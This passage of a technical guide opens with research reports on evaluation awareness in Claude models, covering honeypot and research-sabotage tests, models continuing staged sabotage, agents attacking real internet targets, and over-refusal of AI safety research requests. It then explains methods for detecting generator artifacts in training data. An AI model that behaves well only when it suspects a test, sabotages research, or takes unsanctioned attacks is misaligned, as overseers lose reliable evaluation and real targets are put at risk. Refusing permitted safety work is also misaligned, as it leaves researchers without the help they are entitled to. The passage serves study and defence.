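| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Suppressing some of the directions made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave in scenarios where it otherwise never did. Disturbing ten random directions caused no misbehaviour on the honeypots, so disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the result. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness. The dependence looks limited, since suppressing most of the directions had little or no effect, and even the suppression with the largest effect left Sonnet 4.5 slightly better behaved than Sonnet 4.

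The experiment may not have isolated the effect of test awareness. In one case, the altered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, and Anthropic suggests that the change may have damaged its reasoning. Suppressing suspicion could also make a model worse at noticing fraudulent requests, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Anthropic adds that awareness might improve behaviour just by reminding the model of its ethical principles.

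An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often than the final version, but suppressing awareness made it misbehave more, in some cases more than Sonnet 4. If later training had mainly taught the shortcut, the final version's behaviour should have depended on awareness more than the earlier version's did, but it appeared to depend on it less. Anthropic infers that some of the improvement was independent of awareness. However, the suppression almost always eliminated stated awareness in the earlier version and only reduced it in the final one, so the final version may have kept more of whatever awareness it had.

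### Removing honeypots from the training data

For its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed types of training data that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness. The model's *System Card* (2025) states that Anthropic never trained it on prompts resembling honeypots. Some of the training instead used requests from people facing problems that unethical behaviour would conveniently solve. Anthropic added nothing to discourage the model from mentioning tests. Such training might only have hidden the model's awareness of them.

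Stated awareness seemed to fall at first. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But stated awareness rose again as training continued, and the final version of Opus 4.5 reached about the same level as Sonnet 4.5. Honeypot training therefore can't be necessary for this level of awareness. Anthropic suspects that part of the rise came from training the model to think about the motives behind users' requests, since testing is one possible motive.

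Suppressing awareness of being tested had less effect on Opus 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour increased slightly, and only in some tests, and disturbing random directions often had similar, if weaker, effects. Anthropic judges that behaviour depended on awareness noticeably less in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5. We would expect this difference if honeypot training had taught Sonnet 4.5 to link tests with good behaviour. But Anthropic also changed other training data and used somewhat different directions and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

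Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that models can also recognise training environments that weren't meant as temptations. Features for test awareness were active for a genuine reason in about one in 1,000 training transcripts. One source was an exercise meant to reduce flattery, which began with a long, emotionally intense, prewritten conversation. Another was broken tasks, such as a request to use an empty database or prove a false theorem.

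Anthropic suppressed four directions in Opus 4.6. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more likely to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions from developers. Suppressing the others had much smaller effects, and misbehaviour stayed near zero in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and financial crime. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than in its tests. It adds that checking whether something is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would also check in real use.

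Training a model to be suspicious can also cause over-refusal. Souly and colleagues saw this in their own work when Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format descriptions of test scenarios. On a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, the Claude 4.5 models refused about 60% of the time and Opus 4.6 refused 14%. Anthropic attributes the refusals to language that is common in jailbreaks, such as a user justifying a request at length before making it. In alignment training, requests like these would be hard positives, because they look suspicious but deserve an ordinary answer.

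Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and describes both as "not always verbalized". Counting explicit mentions will therefore miss some of the awareness in these models.

Souly and colleagues' results also suggest that a low rate of stated test awareness may mean only that a model writes less, or that researchers see less of what it writes. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but in some comparisons it was slightly better at telling tests from real use when researchers asked it to. They found no mentions by GPT-5, but they couldn't read that model's reasoning.

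### Making tests more realistic

If models recognise tests by their artifacts, developers can try to remove the artifacts. Anthropic's automated tests of Sonnet 4.5 used a filter to reject implausible messages, and awareness scores were about 25% higher without it. Souly and colleagues went further by rebuilding the tools and working environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for their simulations.

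They distinguish awareness that comes from the environment, such as a tool result that looks fake, from awareness that comes from the task, such as a decision with unusually high stakes. To separate the two, they collected records of real work that UK AISI staff had done with Claude Code and ran the same tasks in their simulation. They then gave models one real and one simulated record and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. For ordinary tasks, the simulation was therefore realistic enough that most models couldn't reliably tell it from real work.

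The models could still pick out the scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, and they often cited the high stakes as a reason. Developers can't remove this cue as they would remove a fake-looking email, because a scenario without high stakes wouldn't test the behaviour that worries them. Souly and colleagues point out that such a cue does no harm if it is equally common in real use. A model that treats high stakes as a sign of a test would then do the same in real high-stakes situations and behave well there, so the danger is greatest where a real opportunity to misbehave looks routine.

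By April 2026, UK AISI had expanded its tests to 297 scenarios. It reports in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* that none of four newer Claude models sabotaged the research on its own initiative. The two most recent, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, also almost never refused to help. But when asked, all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, and UK AISI says it can't rule out that this affected their behaviour.

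UK AISI also tested how the models behaved when the record of their earlier work showed that sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. So the finding that no model starts sabotage doesn't guarantee good behaviour in every staged situation, even from models that can recognise the staging. UK AISI is unsure how well either kind of test predicts what models would do in real research.

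### When the targets are real

A model might also behave worse because it thinks a situation is staged, since nobody gets hurt in a simulation. This possibility became important after a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*. UK AISI had given AI agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to a technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, some of it directed at real people and organisations. UK AISI knows of no resulting harm. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real open-source software project.

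UK AISI was unsure how far Mythos 5 had recognised that its targets were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, the attack is weak evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. Anthropic had found four incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations where such confusion was easier to understand. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

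In October 2026, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack and draws broader lessons about model behaviour and oversight. In September, UK AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The simulations do not show whether the model would treat real targets the same way.

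## How to test whether a model has learned the generator

Developers can't tell from an ordinary test set whether a model has learned to recognise the generator. They have to hide part of the input, change the generator, or test the model on good examples that have been through the generator.

### Warning signs during training

The easiest check is to look at the training loss. If it falls almost to zero within a few steps, as it did with Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o pairs, the model has found an easy way to separate the classes. It may have found an artifact, or the negatives may just be too easy. Plotting the loss separately for each source of negatives shows whether it drops this quickly only on the generated ones.

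A small model that beats much stronger ones is also suspicious. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied models called judges, which read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step that caused the failure. In one set of 311 logs, a program injected a single error into each run. GPT-4.1 named the right step in 58.8% of the logs. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on other logs from the same set, scored at least 99.7%.

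A loss that looks normal proves nothing, though, as the collapse in Pan's fast adversarial training runs showed.

### Hiding part of the input

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a partial-input baseline as a new model, trained from scratch and tested on examples shortened in the same way. If the baseline scores well above chance, the dataset fails the test. If a safety filter's input is a single prompt with no obvious part to hide, a team can train a model on only the prompt's length, punctuation and layout. Results from a model trained on word counts are harder to interpret, because a word such as "bomb" can be real evidence of harm.

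Xu and Gao's version was a simple word-frequency classifier that read one step of a log at a time. Finding the error should require comparing steps, but the classifier picked the faulty step in all 311 logs. They note that the faulty steps may carry traces of the injection, or may state the mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to notice it without the rest of the log.

A near-chance score from a model that sees only part of the input doesn't prove that the data are free of shortcuts. To show this, Feng and colleagues made three copies of every SNLI sentence pair, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A model that sees only the hypothesis can't beat chance on this data, but a model that sees both sentences can score 100% by reading the label in the premise. In another version, they split the label into two code words, one in each sentence,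 so that neither sentence alone revealed it.

They found a similar problem in the real SNLI data. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With the extra word, the model solved 15% of the examples that had seemed hard. For instance, when the noun was "camera", it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, probably because children in photo captions usually smile at cameras.

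If a baseline finds an artifact, the next step is to check whether the full model uses it. One way is to edit examples and see how the full model's answers change, an idea that *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits to Srikanth and Rudinger.

### Training a classifier to name the source

A classifier two-sample test checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. As *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) explains, the test starts by assuming that they do. The tester pools the samples, labels each example with its source, trains a classifier on part of the pool and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are identical and the sources are equally common, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy on n test examples averages 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For 400 test examples, the standard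 deviation is 2.5 percentage points, and accuracy above about 54% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The test is poorly suited to small datasets, according to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), because the examples used for training can't also be used to measure accuracy.

A team should test whether a classifier can tell good examples from the same examples after they have been through the generator. Accuracy near 50% is a pass, and high accuracy means that the generator leaves a trace. Comparing good examples with synthetic negatives is no use, because a classifier should be able to separate those anyway. Comparing natural negatives with synthetic ones is less informative, because high accuracy could come either from generator artifacts or from kinds of error that the synthetic negatives lack.

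A model does not necessarily rely on an example's source just because that source is detectable. *SyNeT* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained robots to judge from images which ground they could drive over. Driving records contain few obstacles, so the researchers used image generators to paint boxes, bicycles, dogs and people into real scenes. Many of these had cropped bodies or distorted shapes. The model's AUC was 0.958 without painted obstacles, 0.973 with hand-picked realistic ones and 0.982 with an unfiltered set in which 80% were visibly flawed.

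The flaws therefore did no measurable harm, but subtler artifacts might have, because the realistic obstacles came from the same generators and could share them. It is also unclear whether the test images in this comparison contained painted obstacles. On a different dataset, Kim and colleagues tested on 900 unaltered images that people had labelled. Models trained with painted obstacles marked under 9% of impassable ground as passable, down from about 10% without them, with each of two training methods. A model that had learned only to spot painted objects would not be expected to improve on unaltered images.

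### Leaving out one generator

A leave-one-generator-out test works like Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, but holds back one generator's negatives at a time. The comparison model should be trained on all the generators with the same total number of examples, because less training data can also lower a score. The model passes if it does about as well as the comparison model. A large drop could come from artifacts or from unfamiliar kinds of bad example, as with Mosscap.

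That ambiguity is smaller when every generator gets the same list of errors to make, but shared instructions, such as those in *HalluPeer*, can also introduce artifacts common to the generators' outputs.

Related generators can share artifacts even without shared instructions. In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of machine-made images, for which the generator's traces are the target property. A detector trained on photographs reconstructed by a component of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, did better on images from diffusion models. Another, trained on photographs restored by SRGAN, a generative adversarial network, did better on images from that family. A model could therefore pass a test on a held-out generator by recognising its family. It is safer to hold out the whole family, for example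 by training on text from language models and testing on negatives that people wrote.

### Testing on natural negatives

The most relevant test uses natural negatives (real bad examples) that the model has never trained on. A team measures what share of them the model catches at its normal threshold, compares this with the catch rate on new synthetic negatives, and checks the false-alarm rate on natural good examples. The model passes if the two catch rates are similar. A much lower rate on natural negatives could mean that the model learned an artifact, that the generator missed some kinds of error, or that the natural negatives are harder.

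Models that never trained on the data can help rule out the last explanation. Xu and Gao did this with AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected failures with natural ones. The table shows how often each method identified the right step.

| Method | Injected failures (108) | Natural failures (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, trained on AFTraj | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Probe, trained on AFTraj | 77.8% | 30.9% |
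| GPT-4.1, no special training | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no special training | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The natural failures weren't much harder for the general-purpose models, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the trained methods' low scores, but subject matter might. All the coding failures were injected, while most of the agent failures were natural. Among the 68 agent failures alone, the word classifier's gap shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, which could be chance. Natural and synthetic negatives should therefore cover the same subjects.

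### The crossed test

A crossed test separates the target property from the generator by including all four combinations of good or bad and natural or processed:

1. Collect natural good and natural bad examples on the same subjects.
2. Pass some good examples through the generator with instructions to keep them good, and make synthetic negatives from others as usual.
3. Have people check that the labels are still right.
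4. Run the finished model on all four groups at one threshold, and record the share of each group that it rejects.

Suppose a model gives these invented results:

| | Natural | Processed by the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% rejected | 60% rejected |
| Bad | 40% rejected | 97% rejected |

The average effect of the property is the difference between bad and good, averaged over the two columns:

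½ [(40 − 5) + (97 − 60)] = 36 points.

The average effect of the generator is the difference between processed and natural, averaged over the two rows:

½ [(60 − 5) + (97 − 40)] = 56 points.

The model has learned something about the target property, but it relies more on the generator. Its accuracy would be 96% on an ordinary test with equal numbers of natural good examples and synthetic bad ones, but 67.5% if the bad examples were natural too.

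The gap between the two effects always equals the rejection rate for processed good examples minus the rate for natural bad ones, here 60 − 40 = 20 points. In these two groups, a model that relied only on the property and one that relied only on the generator would give opposite answers. The gap also depends on the examples, since blatantly bad ones would make the property effect larger. A model clearly passes if the property effect is large and the generator effect is near zero.

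These are standard formulas for experiments with two factors. *SameFact* (2026) uses them to separate the effect of a prompt's framing from the effect of the actions it offers. It also calculates the interaction, which shows whether one factor's effect depends on the other. In the invented example, the interaction is (97 − 60) − (40 − 5) = 2 points, so the averages describe both rows and both columns well.

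### Crossed tests on real models

Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, tested detectors on all four kinds of news article. The table gives the share that a RoBERTa detector flagged as false after three kinds of training. The last two columns come from the formulas above.

| Training articles | Human, true | Machine, true | Human, false | Machine, false | Effect of falsity | Effect of generator |
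|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human true, human false | 16% | 20% | 78% | 85% | 63 | 6 |
| Human true, machine false | 2% | 80% | 12% | 100% | 15 | 83 |
| Human and machine true, machine false | 5% | 20% | 26% | 100% | 50 | 44 |

The detector in the middle row trained on natural positives and synthetic negatives, and it mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. The bottom row shows the effect of including machine-written true articles in the training data, a remedy that *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) had proposed. False alarms on such articles fell from 80% to 20%, but the detector still missed 74% of human-written falsehoods. It is important to read all four cells as well as the averages, which hide this weakness because falsity made a difference of 79 points among machine-written articles and only 21 among human-written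 ones. The true and false machine-written articles also weren't quite comparable, since ChatGPT paraphrased the true ones but made up the false ones.

A crossed test can overturn the interpretation of an earlier result. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the harmful hidden instructions also clashed with the role given to the model, while the harmless ones fitted it. When the researchers added harmful instructions that fitted the role and harmless ones that clashed with it, the clash explained the effect and harm had no clear effect of its own.

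*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports a crossed test of a probe for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe had learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. In benchmark format, it flagged 98.8% of the benchmark questions and 94.5% of the rewritten user requests as tests. It flagged none of the casually worded prompts of either kind. On average, benchmark format raised the flag rate by about 97 percentage points, while being a test raised it by about 2.

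Training a new probe on all four groups reduced the 94.5% to 7.2%. But the prompts used to test it came from the same four groups, and the casual "test" prompts came from a different dataset than the user requests, so the new probe could have learned to recognise the datasets. A team that trains on a crossed set needs to test on another crossed set from different sources.

### Making the processed examples fair

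Processing a good example can change more than intended. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrected spelling mistakes regardless of which feature it was told to change. They therefore rewrite each text twice, first reversing the feature of interest and then restoring it, and compare the two rewrites, since both contain the rewriter's unintended changes. A crossed test compares processed examples with other processed examples for the same reason.

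To check the method, the researchers added misspellings only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A review's first letter shouldn't affect a reward model's score, and with the double rewrite they correctly measured almost no effect. When they compared the originals with single rewrites, they measured a false effect that grew as they added more misspellings.

The method assumes that the rewriter has the same side effects on good examples as on bad ones. A language model may write differently when it invents a falsehood than when it paraphrases the truth, in which case the processed good examples would lack the artifact the test is meant to detect. Having the generator plant an error and then repair it can reduce this risk, because the good example has then been through the same step as the bad ones.

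A team that suspects a particular artifact can move it and leave the rest of the example unchanged. In Xu and Gao's logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error in 310 of 311 cases. When Xu and Gao added relevant reasoning to the later steps, four fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points of accuracy, while GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. The fine-tuned judges rarely named the step where the reasoning now ended, so counting only the answers that moved with the artifact would have missed the problem.

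*Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) uses the generator's record of its changes as a remedy for shortcut learning. The method penalises an image classifier when its output is sensitive to regions outside the target object, such as a background the generator has altered. This would not suit planted errors, because the altered region is then the evidence the classifier needs.

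Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in 2020. Experts, rather than a generator, make small changes to test examples, usually so that the right answer changes. A model passes only if it gets every example in a related group right. The work is slow because each edit needs a person who understands the task, and careless editors can introduce their own patterns, as the crowdworkers who edited SNLI did.

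### When natural bad examples are scarce

A few dozen natural negatives are usually more useful for testing than for training, as long as the team reports how uncertain the result is. With 100 examples in each group, the 20-point gap in the invented example has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 34 points. With only 25 natural bad examples, the interval runs from −1 to 41, so the team could no longer be confident that the generator mattered more. A detector that catches all 20 natural errors in a test could still have a true catch rate as low as 86%.

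Half of the crossed test needs only good examples. In the invented case, the rise from 5% to 60% among good examples would be enough to reveal the problem. But this half can't replace the other, because a detector can pass it and still fail on bad examples. Su and colleagues' third detector did fairly well on machine-written true articles but missed most human-written falsehoods.

Matching examples makes a small sample more informative. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompts that express each harmful intent in four ways, so each intent serves as its own control and differences in topic matter less.

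A team can also look for more natural negatives, such as the failures of a model instructed to do the task properly. If the team searches real traffic, it should also review a random sample of what its detector accepted, because the detector's alerts contain only the cases it can already catch.

Natural data can also help in training. In *WildGuard* (2024), leaving real users' prompts out of a safety classifier's training data lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 10.3 points on a test set of real conversations. A team that wants to train on its natural examples should first set some aside for testing.

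### An order for a safety classifier

A team building a classifier for harmful prompts could run the tests roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Plot the training loss for each source, and train a baseline on only the length, punctuation and layout of the prompts. This takes little computing and no new data.
2. Pass a few thousand harmless prompts through the generator, have people check a sample, and train a classifier to tell them from the originals. Rewriting is cheap: Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice.
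3. Run the safety classifier on the same prompts before and after processing. If it rejects many more of the processed ones, add hard positives to the training data before paying for further tests.
4. Leave out one generator or dataset at a time. Each one requires another training run, which costs almost nothing for a probe but a good deal for a large language model. In that case the team can start by leaving out whole families.
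5. Collect and label natural harmful prompts from real use, then complete the crossed test. Most of the cost is in finding the prompts and paying people who can judge them.
6. Have experts write contrast sets for the boundaries where a mistake would do the most damage, such as between a school chemistry question and a request for help with a weapon.
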